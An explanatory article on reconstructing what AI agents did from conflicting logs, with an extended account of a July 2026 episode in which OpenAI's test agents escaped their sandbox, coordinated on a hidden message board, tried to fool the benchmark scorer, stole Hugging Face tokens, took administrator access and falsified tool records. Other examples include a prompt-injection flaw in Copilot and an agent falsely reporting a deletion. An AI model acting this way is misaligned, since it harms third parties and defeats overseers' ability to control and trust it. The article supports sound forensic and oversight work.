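# Reconstructing what automated systems did when their records conflict

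## What records automated systems leave and why they disagree

Incident reconstruction is the work of establishing, from whatever records survive, what happened in a failure, an accident or a breach. AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools, make this work harder. A single action by an agent passes through several programs, often run by different companies, and each program keeps its own record. Those records can conflict. In an invented example, an employee asks the company's assistant to clear out old drafts, and the next day an investigator finds two entries:

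> Agent's transcript, 14:02:11: "I have deleted budget-old.xlsx."
>
> Storage service's log, 14:00 to 14:10: no delete request for budget-old.xlsx.

An investigator cannot tell from the two lines alone what happened or whether either line is false. The model may have produced its sentence without trying to delete anything. The request may have been sent but failed on the network, or the storage service may have recorded it under a different minute. Somebody may have removed the entry. The investigator can learn more by asking how each line was produced, and following the request from start to finish helps answer that.

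### One request, from the user to the storage service

The chat application stores the employee's message, the account and the time. No record shows what the employee meant by "old", so the agent has to infer it. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) analyses the security of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that browses, edits files and calls tools with its user's privileges. The paper lists deleting the wrong set of files among the failures that need no attacker. When that happens, the employee will dispute the outcome even if every log is accurate.

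The message then reaches the harness, the ordinary software around the model that assembles its input and carries out its tool calls. A tool call is a request by the agent to run a command, query a service or change something outside the model. At each step, the harness builds the context, which is all the text available to the model, including the developer's standing instructions, the employee's message and the results of earlier steps. The harness is therefore the best place to record the model's input. TRACE, the research tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), saves the complete context before each model call, the exact request to the model provider (the company that runs the model), every tool call and every change to files in the agent's workspace. The harness in *L3M* (2026) also keeps time-stamped bookkeeping, such as token counts, that it never sends to the model. A harness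 log can therefore contain information that the model never received and cannot report. However, the harness has no access to what runs at the provider, and the model name in a request may not correspond to a stable underlying model. For this reason, TRACE logs both the name it requested and the name the provider reports back.

The model writes no log. It generates text, which other software stores, and the harness treats some of that text as tool calls. Many models also generate a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer or action. Anything the model outputs about a file depends on its context, which may be incomplete. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it never receives some of the terminal's error messages.

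Next, a tool turns the tool call into a network request. It can record the arguments, the reply and any error code, but not why the agent wanted the deletion, and it may resend a failed request without notifying the harness. The storage service logs only the requests that reach it, recording the time on its own clock, the account, the file and the outcome. Its log identifies the employee and the agent behind the account only if the system was built to pass their identities along.

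A log is a time-stamped list of events written by a program. A transcript is the record of one agent run, with its inputs, outputs, tool calls and results, and sometimes its reasoning. A trace joins log entries from several components through a shared identifier, so an investigator can follow one request through all of them. A trace would help considerably to settle the invented case, because it would show the last component at which the identifier appeared.

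Traces that good are uncommon. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that existing tools widely capture individual model and tool calls but inconsistently record the links between agents and components. Most of these tools run inside the agent's own software, where they record rich context, but only from the parts that a developer has set up for logging. A smaller group records from outside, at the boundary with the network or the operating system. These tools catch activity that the agent's software never logged, but investigators have trouble tying it to a particular agent or task. Few tools record from both places. For the missing deletion, a recorder at the boundary would show whether a request left the machine at all, which is the most useful thing to know. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes one such recorder, makes the same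 distinction between what a framework logged and what crossed the network.

Even a full set of technical records can omit what authorised an action. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a tool history may show that a message was sent without showing which user request authorised the recipient or which policy allowed the message. The paper attributes this gap to the records' purpose, which is to let developers reproduce failures and evaluators score tasks. The records may be complete for those uses.

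### Events, generated text and later summaries

Ordinary code writes the entries in the storage service's log, adding a line whenever execution reaches a certain point, so a line is good evidence that the code got there. But a line that reads "delete called" may be written before the deletion and remain there even if the deletion fails. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that records a database call but omits the query and the returned data, so the action can't be reconstructed. Low-level events can also lack meaning. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts to work out what reports on compromised agents should contain, contrasts a click on some region of a web page with a click on the "approve" button. A log may record only the click's coordinates when the dispute is about the approval.

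Text generated by a model needs different handling. "I have deleted budget-old.xlsx" is a self-report, a statement by an AI system about what it did or why, even though it appears in a file full of timestamps. Transcripts mix self-reports with machine-written tool results, so the investigator should first check what precedes the sentence. If the harness recorded a tool call and a success code from the storage service, two machine-written records conflict and something is wrong with at least one of them. If there is no tool call, the transcript contains no evidence for the deletion beyond the sentence itself. A chain of thought is also generated text, and Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match the reasoning that produces a model's actions.

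Explanations produced afterwards are less direct evidence of what happened. Wang and colleagues discuss Watson, a system that reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs. They class the reconstructed reasoning as inferred because the agent never emitted it. A report from an AI analyst, an AI system used to read records and report what they show, is also inferred. It can be useful and correct, but it adds no new observation of the incident.

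People also write later accounts in audits, internal reviews and press statements, and they may have an interest in what those accounts say. In December 2025, Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had an interruption in a system its customers use. According to The Decoder, four unnamed employees familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed changes by Kiro, an AI coding tool, which chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Standard reports that Amazon, which has a product to defend, told Reuters through a spokesperson that the event was brief and blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, "not AI".

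A summary can also change between drafts. Fortune (2026) reported on internal Amazon documents about a "trend of incidents" that originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. According to CNBC, someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting to discuss the outages. Amazon has said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. Readers can't tell from the final draft alone whether the deletion was a correction or a concealment, but a version history with reasons for each edit would help.

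### Causes of disagreement

Most contradictions come from a short list of causes. The illustrations below are all invented.

| Cause | Illustration | Trace it usually leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Different vantage points | The harness logs a delete call, a network fault stops it, and the storage service logs nothing. | An entry at one component with no partner at the next |
| Clock error | The storage server's clock runs four minutes slow, so the deletion seems to precede the request for it. | The same offset, or a steadily growing one, across many entries |
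| Retries and duplicates | A reply arrives late, the tool resends the request, and the service logs two requests for one instruction. | Near-identical entries seconds apart, the later one often with a "not found" error |
| Shared credentials | The assistant and a cleanup script log in with one account, and the log lists both under its name. | One account active from two machines, or on two unrelated jobs |
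| Shortened or summarised context | The harness replaces early messages with a summary that drops "keep anything signed", and the agent later reports that nobody set a limit. | A sudden fall in the length of the model's input; an instruction in the harness log that later inputs lack |
| Different retention periods | The storage company discards logs after 30 days, while the employer keeps transcripts for a year. | A cut-off date before which nothing survives |
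| Invented statements | The model outputs "I have deleted the file" and never issues a tool call. | A claim with no call or result behind it |
| Deliberate alteration | An administrator removes the entry that shows her own deletion. | Skipped sequence numbers, or a copy elsewhere that still holds the entry; sometimes nothing |

Only alteration requires a person or system to tamper with the record. Disagreements caused by vantage points, clocks, retries, shared accounts, shortened context and retention periods usually arise without anyone intending to mislead. Invented statements, which researchers have documented in real agents, are harder to classify. They need no intent to deceive either, but they add false information to the record, whereas a slow clock only records a real event at the wrong time.

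Records of the same event can disagree for innocent reasons, such as different time zones. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent working on a question about medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from documents tabled in parliament, puts the break-in at around 4 to 5 am on 19 June, Australian Eastern Standard Time. An earlier Information Age article, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, dates it to 18 June. The discrepancy is small, but a lawyer could exploit it. A time zone difference would explain it, since 4 am on 19 June in Canberra is 6 pm on 18 June in Coordinated Universal Time, the standard that many servers use.

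The two organisations also had very different information about the event. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of its own agents' runs. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, received OpenAI's email on 10 September and confirmed on 15 September that the vulnerability existed. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. That failure does not necessarily mean log entries were missing, because the portal may have logged every request without anyone reading the log. When an organisation reports that it saw nothing, an investigator has to ask whether there was no alert, no log entry or no surviving log entry.

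Records can disagree for reasons that look innocent but hide something important. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent whose first attempt at an email fails a policy check. The agent rewrites the message and tries again, and this time a human approves it. If the record omits the failed attempt, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent passed the check the first time or found a way around the policy. Shared credentials raise a similar problem. Pustozerova and colleagues want incident reports to document whether an agent acted with a particular user's permissions or under a separate identity, because otherwise an investigator cannot tell poor identity management from a deliberate bypass of access controls. They add that manipulated context may exist only briefly, before or during a run, so an instruction that steered the agent can be gone by the time anyone looks.

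Differences in retention periods alone can create gaps between records. As of August 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. A customer may therefore have a transcript that the provider no longer has. Expiry removes everything before a certain date, so a gap in the middle of an otherwise intact log needs another explanation, such as an outage in the logging software or deliberate deletion.

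Alteration is the cause that can leave no trace at all, and administrators are not the only ones in a position to do it. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may manipulate logs to conceal what it did, and Li and colleagues note that text supplied by an attacker can distort logs when the agent's software writes it into them. Four terms help to describe the defences:

- **Integrity** is the property that nobody has altered the entries present.
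- **Completeness** is the property that no entry is missing.
- **Tamper-evident** describes a record built so that later changes can come to light, though it does not prevent them.
- **Provenance** is the recorded origin of a piece of data and of the steps that changed it.

*NovaFabric* holds that a log anyone can edit is not evidence. That standard is right once a party has something to gain from an edit, but it seems too strict for a first reconstruction because it would leave most investigators with very little evidence. Nian and colleagues found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches they surveyed.

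Even a perfectly sealed log can be incomplete, because sealing protects only the events that were recorded. Nian and colleagues concede that their measure of coverage cannot distinguish "did not occur" from "was not recorded", and they suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase of a run. In the invented example, the storage service's line "no delete request" has the same ambiguity. It counts as evidence that no request arrived only if the service logs every delete request, logging was running at 14:02, and the log for those ten minutes has survived intact.

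### What contradiction does to accountability

Nian and colleagues define accountability as the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility for violations. In their terms, auditability is the property that makes this possible, and auditing is the work of reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence. Contradictory records undermine all three because each party can point to the record that favours it. In the invented case, the assistant's vendor produces the transcript and the storage company produces its empty log. The employer, who pays both, may have no means of checking either. In real deployments that span several vendors, no single party may hold the complete trace. The party that holds the most may also be reluctant to hand it over, since Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings.

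Records that agree can also mislead. A dashboard, a transcript and an automatic incident summary may all derive from one harness log, in which case they count as only one observation. A single consistent account may only mean that the others have expired or that nobody looked for them. OpenAI reviewed its old runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Without that review, the Medicare intrusion would probably have remained unnoticed, as it was in June, and the record would have contained no contradiction because nobody had claimed that anything happened.

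### What happened, what caused it and who answers for it

Arguments about incidents often confuse what happened, what caused it, and who was responsible. In the Amazon outage, Kiro could have deleted the environment and the access controls could also have been too loose. The two sides mainly disagree about which of these counts as the cause and who should be blamed, although their dispute appears to be about facts. Nian and colleagues ask what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Compliance matters most for deciding responsibility, but causation should be a separate question, because a system can break a rule without causing the harm, or cause it while complying.

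The answers can differ widely, as the invented deletion shows. Suppose the file is gone, and a wider search of the storage log finds a deletion at 13:58 under the account that the assistant shares with a cleanup script. The script's own log shows that the script removed the file. This establishes what happened to the file, and the assistant had no part in it.

The agent may have claimed the deletion because the harness returned a folder listing without the file while the instruction to delete it was still in the model's context. The model may then have generated the sentence that usually follows a successful deletion. An investigator can test this by replaying the recorded episode, unchanged or with one element removed, to see whether the model generates the false sentence again.

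Responsibility for the loss depends on who set the script's deletion rule, who gave the script and the assistant a shared account, and what the vendor promised about the accuracy of the assistant's reports. None of the logs so far contain this information. The employee may also have wanted the file deleted and have no complaint.

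## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, reconstructed three times

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Three groups have published reconstructions. Hugging Face issued a first notice on 16 July and a technical timeline on 27 July. OpenAI published a 38-page report on 26 August. On the same day, two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published what they had found in six days at OpenAI's offices. The accounts agree on most of the sequence. They differ on how many agents took part, what the agents were looking for and which other parties they affected, mostly because each group had different records.

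### What happened

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string, called the flag. OpenAI ran them with some safeguards off, to measure their full ability, and in sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to keep agents off the open internet. Many of the agents could reach Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. On 8 July, agents with impossible tasks began leaving notes for one another on Artifactory, and the notes grew into a message board. Much of the board's traffic concerned ways to fool the scoring, because the agents acted on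 the assumption that a scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. The scorer did not read them.

Agents also reached the internet through Artifactory. On 9 July they took over a test application that a customer of the cloud provider Modal ran without a password, and used it as a base. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face access tokens exposed online and posted them to the board. The next day agents uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's servers first disclose their secrets and later run the agents' commands. By early 12 July agents had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked them out.

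### The evidence behind each account

Hugging Face's reconstruction relies heavily on the attackers' logs, whereas a victim normally works from its own. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the summary of the company's timeline. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the Modal customer's application and matched them to records from its own data-processing servers. From these it reconstructed about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 clusters, between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July (all times are in UTC). noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts of the actions, which peak at 7,677 on 11 July.

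The total is a minimum because Hugging Face recovered only part of the logs and deciphered most but not all of the encrypted material in them. The agents also had unrestricted control of the machine that held those logs, so they could have changed entries before Hugging Face copied them.

Hugging Face could not observe what happened inside OpenAI. In its 16 July notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wrote that it did not know which model powered the agents, and its later timeline relies on OpenAI's public statement for the account of the escape. The notice also described both routes into Hugging Face's servers as ways of running code, whereas the timeline describes the first as a way of reading files. OpenAI's account supports the timeline's description.

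OpenAI had the most evidence: the agents' transcripts, its own network logs and the contents of an outside storage account where agents had staged stolen credentials. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate the key findings. OpenAI's report ends with a table of nearly 70 events from 20 April to 20 July, timed to the minute. Some entries cite web server status codes, so at least those times probably come from server logs. But OpenAI was investigating its own conduct, and to assess harm inside other companies' systems it relied on what those companies told it or on finding no evidence of harm.

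Wijk and colleagues had the agents' chains of thought and messages to one another, which Hugging Face lacked. Their agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. They could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems themselves. The extent of the security compromise was outside their scope.

The three accounts draw on one another. Hugging Face relied on OpenAI's account of the escape, and OpenAI's report drew partly on work by Wijk and colleagues, who took some technical details of the intrusion from the two companies' timelines. Agreement among all three is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. It is strongest where two of the groups reached the same answer from different records.

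### Where the accounts agree, differ or are silent

The Hugging Face column below draws on the company's July notice and on the timeline's summary that Schneier on Security quotes. The full timeline is much more detailed, so a blank in the column means only that the summary has no figure.

| Question | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 9 July, 02:28, to 13 July, 14:14 | 20 April to 20 July | 26 June to 13 July, nearly all from 7 July |
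| Main count | About 17,600 actions | Nearly 70 dated events | Over 70,000 messages and files; about 1,300 transcripts |
| Agents | "The agent", in the singular | Agents running on two models; no total in its account of the intrusion | About 1,200 on the board, about 700 of them in the attack |
| Start of the message board | – | 8 July, 16:01 | 8 July, about 23:00; a smaller board about five hours earlier |
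| Hugging Face tokens found on 10 July | – | 14, at 09:41 | Two, at about 09:40 |
| First files read from a Hugging Face server | – | 11 July, 04:38 | 11 July, about 04:40 |
| First command run on a Hugging Face server | – | 11 July, 16:07 | 11 July, about 16:00 |
| Aim | To steal the test's solutions | To solve the evaluation tasks | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked |
| What agents reached at Hugging Face | Five customer datasets, plus operational metadata | 41 production servers, four private code repositories, rows from private datasets | Some private records and repositories; extent out of scope |
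| Third parties | A customer of an unnamed infrastructure provider | A Modal customer; a user's account at an unnamed "Organization 1" | The Modal customer; targets unconnected with the attack out of scope |
| Sudden stop of many agents, 12 July, about 01:30 | – | No entry | Recorded, cause unknown |
| After 13 July | Outside its period | Attack on OpenAI's own systems, 19 July | Out of scope |

Wijk and colleagues' times for 10 and 11 July match OpenAI's to within a few minutes. Wijk and colleagues estimated theirs from transcripts, and OpenAI probably took many of its own from server logs, so the match is some of the better evidence for the sequence.

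The headline counts of 17,600 and 70,000 shouldn't be expected to match, because they measure different things. Hugging Face's total counts commands and submissions, while a message on the board may have led to no action. Hundreds of agents working through one outside machine with a shared pool of stolen tokens can also look like a single attacker to the company receiving the requests. Hugging Face's first notice did mention "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes", but only OpenAI's records could show how many agents were behind them.

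Some conflicts disappear on closer reading. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes Hugging Face as saying the agents were inside its infrastructure for "roughly two and a half days", although its reconstruction covers four and a half. The shorter figure fits the 58 hours between the first file read on 11 July and the last recovered action, and the agents spent the earlier days on outside systems. The accounts also differ by seven hours on when the message board started, probably for a similar reason. Wijk and colleagues found that the board's founder discovered how to create entries about seven hours before it posted a message to other agents. That puts its first test entry at around 16:00, when OpenAI records the first "message board write". The two accounts apparently describe the same agent but differ on whether a test entry counts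 as a message.

The token counts are harder to reconcile. OpenAI counts 14 valid tokens, while Wijk and colleagues count two working ones, found by the same agent at or near the same minute. The agent may have confirmed two before it tested the rest, but neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues report this. The difference matters to Hugging Face's users because each token belonged to one of them.

The accounts also disagree about what the agents were after. Hugging Face inferred their aim from what they took. Wijk and colleagues had an AI analyst read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' runs. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other runs for about 30%. The researchers had no time to inspect these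 labels carefully, and said the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Their evidence is closer to the agents' reasoning than Hugging Face's, but it supports a more modest conclusion than either account's main claim. Most of these agents had both aims, and a private dataset of earlier runs could have served both.

No account dates anything that the agents did from 14 to 18 July. Hugging Face's reconstruction and the period set for Wijk and colleagues both end on the 13th, and OpenAI's table has no entries between 09:16 that day and 12:03 on the 19th. But the agents were still active after the 13th. According to the researchers' table, about 82,000 of the board's 1.2 million entries fall outside 7 to 13 July, and these must be later because the board did not exist before the 7th.

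### How much the METR and Redwood evidence covered

OpenAI's copy of the message board held about 20 million files and folders. Agents had begun their messages with the same two letters, and filtering on those letters left about 1.2 million entries, which were all the researchers received. The researchers and an OpenAI employee checked a sample of the 18.8 million excluded entries and found much that related to cheating but nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

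More than a million of the 1.2 million entries are fragments of fewer than 6,000 files, which agents had to cut into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post. About 63,000 entries are individual messages, and the researchers estimate that the unclassified entries contain a few thousand more. Together, the files and messages number over 70,000. An investigator who counted every entry as a separate message or file would overstate the total about seventeenfold. The researchers decoded 4,489 of the files but opened or ran far fewer, so most remain unread.

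The researchers needed the agents' transcripts to learn what the agents did, because the board contained only what they posted. On their first visit, at the end of July, the researchers began with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 reconstructed board entries. They asked for more and received about 200 additional transcripts. The full set of board entries arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the researchers wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

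OpenAI had picked those roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Transcripts selected this way are useful for studying how an attack worked, but they cannot show what share of agents joined because they leave out those that did not. On the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts by a simpler rule, taking every ExploitGym run on the two models that mentioned the message board's location between 7 and 13 July. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts.

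The larger set changed several conclusions:

- After the second visit the researchers could sort messages into types but were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. With the full set they could follow projects in which one agent handed out work to hundreds of others.
- They had taken a recurring word on the board for a phase of some project. It turned out to be an agent's name.
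- They learned that agents had falsified some of the tool records in the transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this entirely.

Some findings still rest on the smaller set. The researchers' evidence that agents recognised the attack as outside their task comes partly from samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, which can show that a behaviour occurred but give little indication of how often.

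#### Rebuilding the missing times

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time, but individual actions had no timestamps, and OpenAI told the researchers that it could not restore them in the time available. The researchers therefore looked for tool call results that happened to show the real time, such as a fresh reply from a web server. They spaced the actions evenly between these known times.

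In an invented example, an agent sees the clock at 10:00 and again at 10:40, with three actions in between. The method assigns them to 10:10, 10:20 and 10:30. If the first action started a scan that ran for half an hour, the second came after 10:30, so its estimated time is at least ten minutes too early. Errors of that size matter little for a chart of hourly activity, but they can reverse the order of two discoveries.

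OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 tool calls as a check, and the researchers also hid known times and compared them with the estimates. They report that the estimated times were quite accurate in most cases. Twenty checks can expose an error that shifts most of the times, but are much less likely to find a rare one. If 5% of estimates were badly wrong, 20 randomly chosen checks would miss all of them about 36% of the time. The checks may have missed at least one bad estimate. The researchers found what looked like a falsified tool record from before the message board existed, and concluded that either the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was far off, or nobody had falsified anything.

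#### Tracing 100 messages

To find out how many of the relevant agents they had, the researchers drew 100 random messages from the board, leaving out file fragments, and had an AI analyst search the transcripts for the author of each. It found the exact tool call behind 93. For six more it found the agent, or an agent whose script had sent the message, but not the moment of sending, usually because the transcript ended early or a restart of the sandbox had erased part of it. It could not find the author of one. (The published breakdown of these cases adds up to 101, perhaps because one message fits two of its rows.)

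From this they conclude that their set includes the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity and captures a bit over 90% of the activity itself. The first claim is slightly too strong for the sample alone, because finding 99 of 100 authors gives a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true values that fit the result) of about 94.5% to nearly 100%. For the 93 tool calls found, the interval is about 86% to 97%. A separate estimate that 3 to 4% of the activity was lost to restarts is consistent with the second claim.

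Of 100 messages drawn on the second visit, 15 concerned Hugging Face, and the researchers traced three of those to their authors. That is 20%, but a sample this small is compatible with anything from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI then searched for the same 15 and traced six. Sampling can't explain the difference, because the messages were identical; one search missed authors that the other found. OpenAI also tried about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, traced 25%, and estimated the true share at roughly 30% after allowing for misses. The larger sample narrowed the range but couldn't correct for matches the search overlooked.

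Even a perfect result on 100 messages could leave some agents undetected, because the sample is drawn from messages and the agents that wrote the most dominate it. If a missing agent wrote 60 of the roughly 63,000 messages, the chance that the sample would include any of them is about one in eleven. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would never appear in the sample, and the rule that selected most of the transcripts would exclude it too. Agents also communicated outside the main board, including by passing some files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication on Artifactory, a figure the researchers found plausible but did not check carefully. These gaps cast little doubt on the broad account of 700 agents in a coordinated attack, but they mean that the records can't support a claim that no agent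 did a particular thing.

### Whether anyone had altered the records

Agents in this incident found ways to make the recorded command or its result differ from what had happened, so checking an agent's claim against the recorded tool call and result, as with the invented deletion, was not always reliable. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contain altered tool records.

The researchers found only small, obvious tests, in which an agent changed the result of a harmless command to see whether it could. When agents reasoned about altering transcripts, they considered the automated scorer, not human investigators. Preparing an alteration also left visible steps in the transcript. The researchers looked for subtler or larger alterations and found none. They argue that if agents had managed undetectable ones, some half-successful attempts should have turned up too. This argument is reasonable,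 but it is weaker if a method spread between agents as a finished tool, as these methods did.

The researchers do not rule out subtler cases, and they expect the true share to be somewhat above 7%. Their search missed at least one alteration they knew of from other evidence, made by the agent that had founded the message board. Because the AI analysts that ran the search made errors, the 96 cases are a minimum. An investigator can still use these transcripts to follow hundreds of agents over several days, but a finding that depends on one tool result in one transcript needs support from a record the agent could not reach, such as Hugging Face's server logs.

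By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had administrator access to the cluster of machines that hosted it, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues consider it unlikely that agents materially changed the board, because agents had little reason to try and the transcripts show only a few attempts to edit or delete messages, all unsuccessful. But their transcripts stop on 13 July, so they don't cover the 19th.

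OpenAI's own table lengthens the period of risk, because it records that agents forged an administrator credential for Artifactory itself at 08:46 on 13 July, a week before the copy. In the first hours of 20 July, the day they copied the system, OpenAI's staff also disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. These were sensible steps to contain an attack, but an investigator would want to know whether staff copied the system first.

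### How the two companies connected their findings

Hugging Face's notice of 16 July described an attack by unidentified AI agents. OpenAI had run those agents, but it read the notice as a customer would. According to its report, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists that contact under 16 July.

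At 12:03 on 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity linked to Artifactory. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and began stopping those runs at 17:37. They had no sign of a link to Hugging Face. On 20 July they examined files from the account at Organization 1, the outside storage service, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, and it replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to the intrusion into its own systems.

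Matching credentials made a connection possible but did not prove it, because unrelated attackers can steal the same secret. Hugging Face then reported that the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account had appeared in its own investigation. An address from inside OpenAI's research environment is much harder to explain as coincidence. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

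Identifying the attacker took a week after Hugging Face shut the agents out, which fits a Reuters report, relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community*, that it took about that long. Each company had part of the evidence, since Hugging Face had records of the attack and OpenAI had the agents' transcripts. Hugging Face's logs may have pointed to OpenAI earlier. Wijk and colleagues report that on 10 July Hugging Face rejected some agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. But traffic from a customer is not suspicious in itself, and without the stolen credentials or the storage account, Hugging Face had little reason to single it out.

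OpenAI had less excuse for missing the connections among its own records. In late May one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert when agents scanned the research network for open services. Responders traced the scans to an ExploitGym run and identified the improvised message board and the use of Artifactory to reach other systems. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

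On 4 July heavy agent traffic took Artifactory down, and on 5 July another alert led to a second investigation. Responders found an unauthorised user account and evidence that agents had taken administrator-level control. OpenAI took the service offline, preserved its storage, blocked the route the agents had used and started a new copy. It treated the episode as a security flaw and fixed it. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication, although responders had identified the board eight days earlier. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and within a day or so agents had built a new board.

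OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues did not test that claim because OpenAI's planned remedies were outside their scope. The 27 June alert appears in the body of OpenAI's report but not in the table of key events at the end, so a reader who relied on the table would date the first warning to 5 July.

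## Choosing what to record and how long to keep it

The researchers who investigated the July intrusion had to estimate when most actions happened because the transcripts didn't include a time for each one. An investigator can sometimes work around a missing field like this but can't restore it. Much therefore depends on what the deployer (the organisation that puts an agent to work) decides before any incident about which facts to save, where to capture them, how to link them and when to delete them.

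### Which facts to save

Ezell et al. and Nian et al. both list what an agent's record should contain, but for different purposes. Ezell et al. want to explain why an agent failed, so their list covers anything that could have shaped its behaviour: logs of every component's inputs and outputs, documentation of the system and its changes, and information about each tool. They say an incident report should give the exact model version, the non-sensitive settings, a description of each tool and a redacted log, while the developer should keep the complete log and the confidential documentation for investigators who ask.

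To decide whether an agent complied with a policy and who was responsible, Nian and colleagues start from the actions that a policy might govern, such as tool calls, file operations, database queries, approvals and handovers between agents. They measure how many of these actions appear in the log, and how many of the fields needed to reconstruct each action remain. A log that records only each tool's name can score 100% on the first measure and close to zero on the second.

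| Fact | Ezell and colleagues | Nian and colleagues | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model input | Yes, including the developer's instructions and outside content | Inputs to the actions that a policy covers | What information did the model have? |
| Model and prompt version | Yes, with settings such as the random seed | Versions of add-on skills only | Had anything changed since the agent last worked properly? |
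| Tool arguments and results | Yes, with the tool's state before and after | Yes | What did the agent request, and what came back? |
| Permissions in force | How the agent gained access to each tool | Any field that the policy in question needs | Was the agent allowed to do this? |
| Approvals | Not listed | Yes | Did a person agree to this action? |
| Delegation | Logs of every model involved, but no chain linking them | Yes, back to the person who made the request | Who set this in motion? |
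| Memory changes | Stored data available to a tool | Not listed as a separate action | What carried over from an earlier run? |

A deployer needs both lists, because the first omits approvals and an investigator with only the records on the second could not rerun the model under the same conditions.

The full input matters most when an outsider wrote part of it. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public advisories describe the attack, but Ezell and colleagues point out that they omit the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts and the outputs, which an investigator would need to explain why Copilot complied. The version of the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, also matters. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began to mention an alleged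 "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company traced this to a change in Grok's system prompt. A record of only users' questions and Grok's answers would have shown the behaviour but not its cause.

An agent often acts at the end of a chain in which a person instructs one agent, which instructs another. According to Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, existing authorisation software typically keeps only the most recent caller in this chain. The paper instead defines an agent's authority as the unexpired permissions that every member of the chain holds. In an invented example, an employee may read, edit and delete files. She gives a planning agent permission to read and delete, and a second agent working for it has an account that can read and edit. All three share only the permission to read,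 so the second agent exceeds its authority if it edits a file, even though its account allows it to. An investigator can detect this only if the record includes the whole chain and each member's permissions at the time of the edit, because permissions looked up months later may be different.

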